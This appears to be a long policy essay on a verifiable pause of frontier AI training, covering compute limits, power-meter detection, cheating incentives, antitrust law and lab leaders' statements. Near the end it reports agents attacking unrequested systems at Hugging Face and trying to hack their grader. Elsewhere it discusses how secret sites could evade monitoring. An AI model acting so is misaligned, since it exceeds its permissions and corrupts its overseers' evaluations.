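A training limit of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly hard to break at a secret site, because a lab cheating with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach it. The same lab could pass a limit of 10²⁵ in a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. But a high limit does little to stop a lab that is behind from catching up.

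Thresholds also tend to miss the further training that makes a finished model more capable. One of the four proposals sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this training. A container with 100 chips could reach that limit in about a month, and satellites would not detect it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The labs could declare their data centres, so the main task in a voluntary pause would be to check that the chips inside weren't training anything forbidden. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose doing this with a power meter on the building's supply. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This makes the building's power use rise and fall at the same rate. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern.

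The beat drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. Even against the best disguise they found, it detected at least 87% of runs within a day.

The results are encouraging for such a cheap device, but no one has yet tried the method on a real data centre. It detects training by its rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off. It might also miss some reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that training generating answers, much as it does for customers.

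The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so if auditors tested 20 data centres every day, they could expect a false alarm about once every 50 days. If any alarm released every lab from its promise, the pause might not last two months. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection, and someone other than the labs should decide what the inspectors have found.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more revealing checks. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips ran, which would give inspectors the clearest view. But the chips' designer might have left a back door, and owners might have to replace older chips. Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the traffic and compare it with the work the lab had declared. Auditors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on their own machines to see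 whether the results matched, and check that the declared work accounted for all the computing the chips had done. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that a determined cheat could probably get round all of these checks until engineers had done much more development and testing.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, because they need no new technology and have many precedents. Interviews with staff are nearly as simple. Either could uncover almost any kind of cheating, including plans that meters would not detect, but both depend on how many people know and how loyal they are. A full-scale training run would be hard to keep secret because it involves many employees, while a dozen trusted people might hide a small project for years.

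Resident inspectors can check that machines are where the lab says they are and that idle ones are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power to a whole data centre as the most reliable check, since nobody can train a model on chips that are off. Frontier labs would resist that because they need the chips to earn money. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators might become the first inspectors of a pause.

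A pause that began tomorrow would have to rely mainly on declared sites, satellite images, inspectors and protected whistleblowers, with power meters as a promising addition. These would probably be enough to catch a major American lab doing a full-scale training run, but they wouldn't be enough to catch a determined government or a lab that ran only small experiments.

### Research that needs few chips

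Much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which let a lab train an equally good model with less computing power. Researchers can test many of these algorithms on small models. A lab could therefore keep every large cluster idle throughout the pause and still find a much better way to train its next model.

Better methods would also make any fixed threshold less effective over time. If they cut the computation needed for a given model to a third each year, after two years a lab could use 10²⁶ operations to build what had once required 9 × 10²⁶. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the limit would have to keep falling to cover the same dangers, and a hidden site can exceed a lower limit more easily.

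Existing AI models could make this worse by doing some of the research themselves. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. By April 2026 it was making the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating this result as a real-world speedup, but a lab could continue this sort of work during a pause without using many chips.

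A ban on such research would be very hard to enforce. The protesters want capability researchers to move to alignment, but both groups train small models and try to understand why the models behave as they do, so an inspector might not be able to tell their experiments apart. It is probably better to accept that algorithms will improve and plan for it, for example by requiring labs to resume in stages.

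### How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat

Verification doesn't have to be instant to deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab gets 3 from a joint pause, 4 from racing while its rival pauses, and 1 when both race. Treat these as the rates at which a lab gains over the planned length of the pause. Suppose that it cheats from the first day, and that its rival resumes training as soon as it finds out. If the cheating stays hidden for a fraction h of the period, the cheat gets:

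4h + 1 × (1 − h) = 1 + 3h

Honest pausing is worth 3, so a lab gains more by cheating if the cheating stays hidden for more than two thirds of the pause (h > 2/3). In a two-year pause, the inspectors would have 16 months to find it.

But a secret lead in AI may be worth far more than 4. If it is worth 10, a lab that cheats gets 1 + 9h, and it does better by cheating if h is more than two ninths, or about 22%. The inspectors then have just over five months to catch it. If the lead is worth 41, they have about five weeks.

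The delay that matters lasts from the start of the cheating until the rival resumes training, not just until an inspector becomes suspicious. Suppose an auditor reports monthly and takes another month to investigate, and the rival then needs a month to restart. Those three months are 12.5% of a two-year pause, so a lab wouldn't gain by cheating even for a lead worth 10. In a six-month pause like the one in the 2023 open letter, the same three months would be half the period and a lead worth 10 would easily justify cheating, so short pauses need faster inspectors.

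A fixed end date would also encourage cheating. If a lab started cheating three months before the end, the pause would be over before its rival could respond, and the lab would gain an advantage for those months without being penalized. Every lab can work this out in advance, so a pause with a published end date would be most likely to break down in its last few months. Penalties that still apply after the pause ends would help.

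The calculation also assumes that a lab that cheats loses its advantage once its rivals find out. If the lab keeps part of its lead and gets 2 afterwards instead of 1, a hidden lead worth 4 makes cheating worthwhile when it stays hidden for more than half the period. If the lab gets more than 3 afterwards, cheating is worthwhile however quickly inspectors discover it. This could easily happen if the secret model were good enough to help build its successor. An agreement should therefore require a lab that cheats to delete whatever it trained while inspectors watch.

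If the power meter works as well in practice as in simulation, a one-day delay in detection would hardly matter at a declared data centre, because it is about 0.1% of a two-year pause. The main risk is an undeclared site that nobody finds.

### Whether China would wait

The *Pacing the Frontier* petition of July 2026 asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a reply from the economist Christian Catalini: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

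This is a good objection to a pause by American labs alone, and to the versions of Trazzi's demand that left China out, but not to a pledge whose condition includes the Chinese labs. If DeepSeek kept training, the condition would fail, so the American labs could keep training too and would have lost nothing by promising. Judging by Catalini's question, though, the condition might never be met, in which case the pledge would be harmless but useless.

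Whether a pause must include Chinese labs depends partly on how far behind they are. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. On that estimate, American labs could pause alone for six months and still be slightly ahead, but a two-year pause would put them well behind. These figures are rough, since Chinese labs might slow down without new American models to learn from, but they suggest that only a short pause could begin without China.

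China's biggest handicap is a shortage of chips. Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier chips and attributes only 1.12 million of them, about 6%, to China, though some of the untraced ones may be there too. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, argues that the American lead rests mainly on its advantage in chips and that China is determined to erase it. He thinks a global pause is impossible without Beijing, and he doesn't expect Beijing to join. He also criticises Anthropic's institute for never mentioning China in its essay.

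China would have an obvious reason to refuse a pause, because it would be left in second place. But it might prefer a joint pause to losing the race outright if it feared that a rival's AI was about to start building its own successors. Its choice would probably depend on how close it thought the Americans were to that point.

US-Chinese diplomacy in late 2026 is only slightly encouraging. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed in September to begin talks by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then outlined an agenda of pre-release testing of advanced models, ways to keep humans in control and a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed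 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* adds that the US will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

None of these reports mentions a limit on training. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei also regards a full pause as the hardest international agreement to reach, harder than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, joint testing of new models, or a speed limit on AI that improves itself. So there is little sign that China would join a pause, but nobody seems to have made it a specific offer.

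Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, include Meta and several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Epoch has estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by between about three months and about a year, depending on the date and method. The pledge would have to cover any open-weight developer that could reach the frontier during the pause.

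These companies are easy to watch in one way, because they announce their models publicly. But nobody can recall a model after its release. Thousands of people could continue training it on small clusters, and no agreement could include them all. The labs would have to accept some progress of this kind and focus on preventing the release of new frontier models.

### When an agreement to pause breaks competition law

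Even if the labs found a way to check on each other, an agreement to use it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are one of these.

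In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a formal pause could fall into that category, since the labs would be promising one another not to develop and sell new products. Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and judges couldn't make an exception for an industry that considered competition unsafe.

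Felstead concedes that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. He also points out that the firm commitments, notice to rivals, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

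A lab that decides on its own to pause runs little antitrust risk, because the statute requires an agreement. Competitors also don't break the law merely by watching one another and acting alike. The Supreme Court said so in 1993 about companies that match each other's prices, and similar reasoning could protect a lab that paused after seeing its rivals pause.

A public conditional pledge lies somewhere in between, because it comes from one company but announces the terms on which that company would stop competing. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court held that competitors could form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to a common plan, even without discussing it first. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using an earnings call to propose terms for ending a price war, and it did not need anyone to have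 accepted the offer.

A single lab chief can therefore probably defend a general statement that he would pause if others did, especially if he addresses it to the public and explains it on safety grounds. The risk rises if seven labs publish matching statements with the same auditor and start date. A document that takes effect once all of them have signed is plainly an agreement. This is unfortunate, because signatures were the best way to stop the labs from waiting for each other indefinitely.

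EU law presents a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A pause would also restrict technical development, though it would be meant to prevent harm, whereas the carmakers' agreement held back a safety improvement.

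Article 101 does allow an agreement that contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to and doesn't eliminate competition. A short, well-supervised pause might conceivably meet that test, though the labs would have to prove it. American labs sell their models in Europe, so they couldn't ignore these rules.

### What lab chiefs said about an exemption

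Amodei wrote in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that his chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis "endorsed variations within hours" of Amodei's request. Altman, however, was evidently keener on slowing down than on the waiver.

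Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were talking about different things. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, and labs can probably exchange similar warnings about dangerous models. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and a joint pause would do both. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing statutes offer only partial protection, and suggests that a court would view labs more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables.

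Federal officials were wary. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few allied companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The labs kept trying, and by early October they had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

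Private plaintiffs moved faster than the regulators. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that by 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a new lawsuit had accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The lawsuit doesn't prove that they had an agreement, but it shows that public talk of slowing down together can get a lab sued before anyone has paused.

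Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be the quickest remedy. A lab could describe a proposed pause to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many favoured such guidance. But a letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that the states oppose exceptions for particular industries.

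Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring labs to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, because labs that stop to comply with a law aren't conspiring. Writing in June 2026, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

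## How Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind answered

Hassabis never made the promise Trazzi wanted. He came closest at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when a journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He began his answer with "I think so". That was a change from 2023, when he thought a pause might make things worse.

### Why he refused to sign in 2023

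*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, gives Hassabis's reasons for not signing the Future of Life Institute's letter. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis gave these reasons later, so they may be slightly neater than his thinking at the time.

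Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month moratorium wouldn't help because only the people who signed would stop. "You need the whole world to pause, including China," he said, and he asked who would have monitored it. He also worried that if labs stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a programmer in his parents' garage might end up with a computer as powerful as a data centre. The race was already "insane", but he saw some hope in the fact that it had only a few leaders, who all knew each other, whereas he thought a moratorium would leave the world at the mercy of "random actors".

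A conditional pledge deals with Hassabis's points about China and monitoring. Trazzi's open letter made the pause depend on Chinese companies too, and his group's February 2026 text added independent auditors. Hassabis could have kept both objections and still made the promise, since DeepMind wouldn't have had to stop until the other labs met those conditions. But his hardware objection would apply even if every lab in the world stopped and inspectors confirmed that they had.

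Two months after the letter, he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He told Mallaby that he had thought "long and hard" about it and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He described the chance of catastrophe only as "nonzero", and expected things to go well if there was time to do the work properly. That condition is awkward for someone who objects to pausing, because a pause is the most obvious way to get more time.

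### Whether better chips would make a pause backfire

People often call Hassabis's objection the hardware overhang argument. Computing power piles up during a pause, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends.

Rough arithmetic helps test the garage example. A single H100 chip would need about 1,600 years to do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outsiders estimate GPT-4's training took. The table assumes that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, and that better methods divide the computation needed by three each year. It shows how long the programmer would need to train an equally good model if he spent the price of one H100 on new hardware at the end of the pause.

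| Length of pause | With better chips only | With better chips and better methods |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1,600 years | 1,600 years |
| Six months | 1,400 years | 800 years |
| Two years | 900 years | 100 years |
| Ten years | 100 years | 15 hours |

With better chips alone, the programmer would still need a century after a ten-year pause. The 15-hour figure comes mostly from better methods, and it depends on researchers finding them at the same rate for a decade while the frontier labs are paused. That is hard to believe, though nobody knows how much the rate would fall. In any case, the letter Hassabis refused to sign asked for a pause of at least six months, and after six months the programmer would not be a threat.

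He would get the better chips even if nobody paused. A pause only changes how far ahead of him the leading labs are when he gets them. Hassabis evidently thinks the world is safer if a few responsible companies keep a long lead, perhaps because they could use their better models to defend against his. Someone who thinks those companies are the main danger won't find that lead reassuring.

The overhang argument is more convincing when applied to the labs themselves. If a lab doubles its stock of chips each year during a two-year pause and methods improve as before, its next model could be equivalent to one trained with 36 times as much computing power as its last (4 times from chips and 9 times from better methods). Without a pause, the lab would probably have built several models in between and learned something from each.

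An agreement could prevent such a leap by making labs resume in stages. If each new model could use at most three times the effective computing power of the one before, with testing in between, a lab would need four models to reach 36 times the starting level. The agreement could also limit purchases of new chips, although labs would want more of them to serve customers. The hardware argument is therefore a poor reason to refuse a pause, since careful planning for how the pause ends could address the problem.

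Hassabis seems comfortable with a slowdown that also affects hardware. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, while discussing shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory, Hassabis said "it may be a good thing" for AI to progress less quickly. A memory shortage holds back chips and models together, so it doesn't leave labs with a stockpile of unused computing power.

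### What happened to the strikers' letter

Trazzi posted during his fast that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his open letter. "We can assume he's now read it," he wrote, according to Waite. This is only Trazzi's account, and even if it is right, Hassabis may have felt no need to reply.

Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Particle News, an automated digest of news reports and therefore a weak source. Hassabis doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about the strike while it lasted. Trazzi ended his fast without getting the statement he had asked for.

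### The answer at Davos

Four months later, Emily Chang of Bloomberg put a very similar idea to Hassabis. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates her interview with him at Davos to 20 January. The journalist Robert Wright quoted the exchange in his newsletter that week, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces Wright's account.

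Chang asked Hassabis to suppose that every rival company, in any country, was ready to pause work on larger models, so that regulation could catch up and society could adjust. "Would you advocate for that?" she asked.

"I think so," Hassabis replied. He said he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. He imagined an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the world's best minds would take "the final steps" together. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help work out what people wanted from the technology.

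Then he explained why he didn't expect it to happen soon. A pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless, he said, without worldwide agreement on at least "some kind of minimum standards". He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Hassabis generally favoured going more slowly that week. In a joint session with Amodei, he said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than the one they were predicting, and Amodei agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. So he probably meant his "I think so", although a slightly slower pace is much less drastic than a pause.

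### How close he came to making the promise

Chang asked what Hassabis would advocate, while Trazzi's demand was about what DeepMind would do. A chief executive can advocate a pause and still keep training models until somebody else arranges one. Hassabis could also have advocated a pause without Alphabet's permission, but he would have needed it to carry one out.

Hassabis's condition was also stricter than the one in the question. Chang had mentioned only companies, but Hassabis wanted the whole world to agree, which would include governments. If his answer were a pledge, any country that refused could release DeepMind from it. He also mentioned minimum standards, which might make the condition easier to meet, since countries could agree on standards without pausing anything. It isn't clear from his answer whether he meant agreement on a pause or on standards.

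The CERN idea creates a different problem, because the scientists in such a laboratory would be building AGI. They would be working together, presumably more slowly and with more outside advice, so the race would be over. But the protesters wanted frontier development to stop, and in Hassabis's version it would move to a shared site. (His proposal does partly answer the question he had put to supporters of a moratorium, which was how stopping would advance safety.)

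Campaigners treated the answer as a first step, and PauseAI counted it as support for a pause in principle. PauseAI's description is fair in the ordinary sense of the words, because Hassabis had gone from arguing that a pause might backfire to saying he would probably advocate one. But his answer was not the commitment that Stop the AI Race meant by the phrase, and his "I think so" is no firmer than the "expects" that Trazzi later rejected.

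Wright was less impressed than the campaigners. He thought the answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the promise Trazzi wanted, which was meant to be easy to make. The promise would at least have given rivals a definite statement to respond to.

### Whether the hunger strike caused the answer

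There is no good evidence that the hunger strike influenced Hassabis's answer. The timing fits, and Chang's question was so close to Trazzi's demand that she may have got the idea from the strike. But Hassabis didn't mention the strikers, and he described a joint scientific effort as something he had been talking about for years. Amodei also favoured a slower pace that week, although the man who had fasted outside his office had asked for something quite different.

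The strike could still have had an effect that nobody recorded, for example by making Hassabis think about the question before Chang asked it. But most of the credit for getting an answer belongs to Chang, because she asked him face to face and in front of an audience.

### A standards body that could slow the labs

On 14 July 2026, three days after marchers walked to Google DeepMind's San Francisco office, Hassabis published a plan for regulating frontier AI. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), so the march can't have prompted the plan.

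In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests worked well, a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the American market.

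The body could also take stricter measures if the danger grew, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This clause is the closest the plan comes to what the protesters wanted. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* describes it as potentially a mandated pause. That interpretation is generous, because Hassabis wrote only of "coordinating" a slowdown and didn't explain who would deem it necessary or what would happen to a lab that ignored the request.

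His plan would still fill some of the gaps in Trazzi's demand. The body would decide which companies counted as frontier labs by testing their models against regularly updated benchmarks, so newcomers would join the list automatically. It could also judge whether a lab had slowed down, which would be better than leaving each lab to judge its rivals. A slowdown under federal supervision would probably carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement, especially if Congress gave the body clear authority.

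But the tests would apply only to models that a company wanted to release. A lab could keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to build a better one. Trazzi's early demand about releases had the same weakness. The plan would cover Chinese models sold in the United States but couldn't stop a Chinese lab from training them at home. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the tests showed that a model was dangerous. Aaron Scher, whose work on verifying treaties appears above, doubted that the body could enforce a slowdown.

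The plan also leaves out what Google DeepMind would do on its own. Hassabis described the labs as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and complained that they weren't giving themselves enough time, but he didn't say that his own lab would stop if the others did. He left that decision to an institution that didn't yet exist, though he told Axios he hoped it would be working by the end of the year.

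### After he stopped running the lab

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August. He became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Anyone who wants the promise from the person in charge of training Gemini now has to ask Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai and would still need his agreement.

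Google was also struggling to keep up. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and several senior researchers had left. So rivals might have found its pledge less self-serving than one from the leader. But a company that is behind may be especially reluctant to pause before it catches up.

When Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, Hassabis endorsed his essay within hours. He wrote that it pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work, and he linked to his own proposal for a standards body. Río Negro ran the headline *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* ("Google backed a pause in artificial intelligence"), which overstates what happened. Amodei had proposed slowing down, and Hassabis had endorsed the direction.

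Altman's reply the same day was more useful. TheWrap quotes him committing to give independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI, as Amodei had promised to do at Anthropic. Hassabis's post contained no such commitment. In July, Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, largely for AI infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure will serve customers, so the spending doesn't prove that Hassabis was insincere, but Alphabet was not preparing to train less.

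Hassabis became more worried during the autumn but didn't ask for a pause. On 14 October he told a summit in Dublin that recent hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots", and that major incidents could follow within a couple of years if companies and governments didn't do more. According to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026), he wanted the industry to learn about containment from biology and nuclear power. He again supported a standards body. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* reports that he thought an international one would eventually be necessary.

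Later that month he sounded much less keen on rules. He told The Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives a fuller version in Chinese, in which he says it is completely wrong to regulate something people don't yet fully understand.

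The Free Press Journal finds this hard to reconcile with his warning in Dublin. He may prefer a flexible body of experts to detailed laws, since he argued there that ordinary regulation would struggle to keep up with the technology. But his July plan would eventually keep models that failed the tests off the American market, which is also regulation. If governments must wait until they fully understand AI, the systems he is worried about may arrive first.

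Earlier in 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years. In the October profile, republished in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it in two to three. That puts the "final steps" he spoke of at Davos in 2028 or 2029, so a two-year pause that began immediately would take up most of the time he thinks is left.

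## How Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI answered

Two weeks into Reichstadter's fast, Anthropic had not replied to him publicly and was still building Claude. In June 2026, the company's research institute came close to pledging to pause if rival labs did too. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Musk agreed with him about slowing down, which is different from promising to stop.

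### Amodei at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage in January 2026. Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's forecast and asked, "Why can't we slow down to Demis's timeline?" Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, who was chairing the session, replied, "Well, you could just slow down."

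He said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said this would leave only a competition "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident" they could work out.

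This apparent offer to DeepMind depended on the US government, which was then willing to sell China the chips. If Hassabis had stopped training Gemini the next day, Amodei would not have been obliged to do anything. An agreement between the two men also wouldn't have slowed OpenAI, xAI or Meta, and a chip ban would have slowed Chinese labs without stopping them.

But the slowdown he wished for, stretching one or two years to five or ten, would mean a delay of at least three years, longer than most proposed pauses.

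When Minton Beddoes suggested in the same session that everyone should hope AI took longer, either Amodei or Hassabis replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer credits the reply to Amodei, but the transcript labels Hassabis as the speaker. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so its speaker labels may be wrong. The attribution matters little because both men had already said they would like more time.

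### The Anthropic Institute's "we expect"

Anthropic came closest to the pledge in *When AI builds itself*, an essay its institute published on 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark wrote that "we expect" Anthropic "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other frontier companies verifiably did so. As Trazzi wanted, Anthropic's action would depend on its rivals acting. The statement also describes what the company would do, whereas Hassabis had told Chang only what he would advocate.

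The words "we expect" make Favaro and Clark's statement a forecast. If every rival stopped and Anthropic carried on, they would have been wrong, but nobody would have broken a promise. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his forecast deserves some weight, but Amodei and the board would make the decision. Trazzi's objection to a chief executive who "expects" to pause also applies here.

"Slow down or temporarily pause" lets Anthropic choose between two very different actions. If it normally finishes three new models a year and its rivals stop completely, it could slow down to two a year and still pull further ahead. Favaro and Clark probably meant that the company would match whatever its rivals did, but their wording doesn't require that. "Temporarily" could also mean a month or five years.

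The condition covers rivals at the frontier. This is sensible, because otherwise a small start-up could release Anthropic from pausing by refusing to stop. But it is unclear whether a Chinese lab seven months behind would count. Goldstein's complaint that the essay never mentions China matters most here, because how Anthropic answers that question could decide whether the condition is ever met.

"Verifiably" is the best word in the sentence, and most of Trazzi's wordings had no equivalent. But the systems for verifying such a pause don't exist yet, so the condition can't be met if Favaro and Clark meant something like the inspections under an arms treaty. If they would accept resident inspectors, satellite images and protected whistleblowers, a pause by the American labs could meet it much sooner. Without an agreed standard, Anthropic would decide for itself whether the condition had been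 met.

Anthropic could have turned the forecast into a commitment less than five weeks later, when it issued version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and revised a definition in the appendix on competitors. But the appendix still allowed it to continue training after every rival had stopped. This suggests that the June sentence described an attitude inside the company that Anthropic wasn't ready to make a rule.

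### What the employees asked for in July

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was partly an attempt to get the missing verification built. Its website eventually listed 1,386 signatories.

The website calls the signatories employees, though some of them run the companies. Amodei signed, as did Clark and Kaplan, who in February had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise of a unilateral pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. So did Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

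They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Their reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" if AI begins to improve itself faster than people can understand or control it.

The signatories promised nothing on behalf of their companies, so this is not a pledge to pause. Amodei could sign it and approve a new training run the same day without contradicting himself. If the US government had granted the request in full, the result would have been a research programme and eventually some tools, which someone would still have had to decide to use. The request also covers only AI development carried out by AI, while the marchers wanted all frontier development to stop.

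The petition may still have helped. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab should pause if it thinks its rivals are more likely than not to do the same, so it matters what rivals' chief scientists are willing to say in public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason, saying he signed to help "establish common knowledge" that the labs might need ways to coordinate. But signing was easy, so it was only weak evidence of what anyone would do.

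Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. He was right to raise this, because engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI could have begun work on a way to verify each other's training runs without waiting for the government, if their lawyers agreed. Sutskever was more cautious. He thought such a scheme would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

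### Amodei's September essay

Two developments persuaded Amodei that slowing down was now urgent. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, he wrote, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

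In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also explains why he saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models became critically capable.

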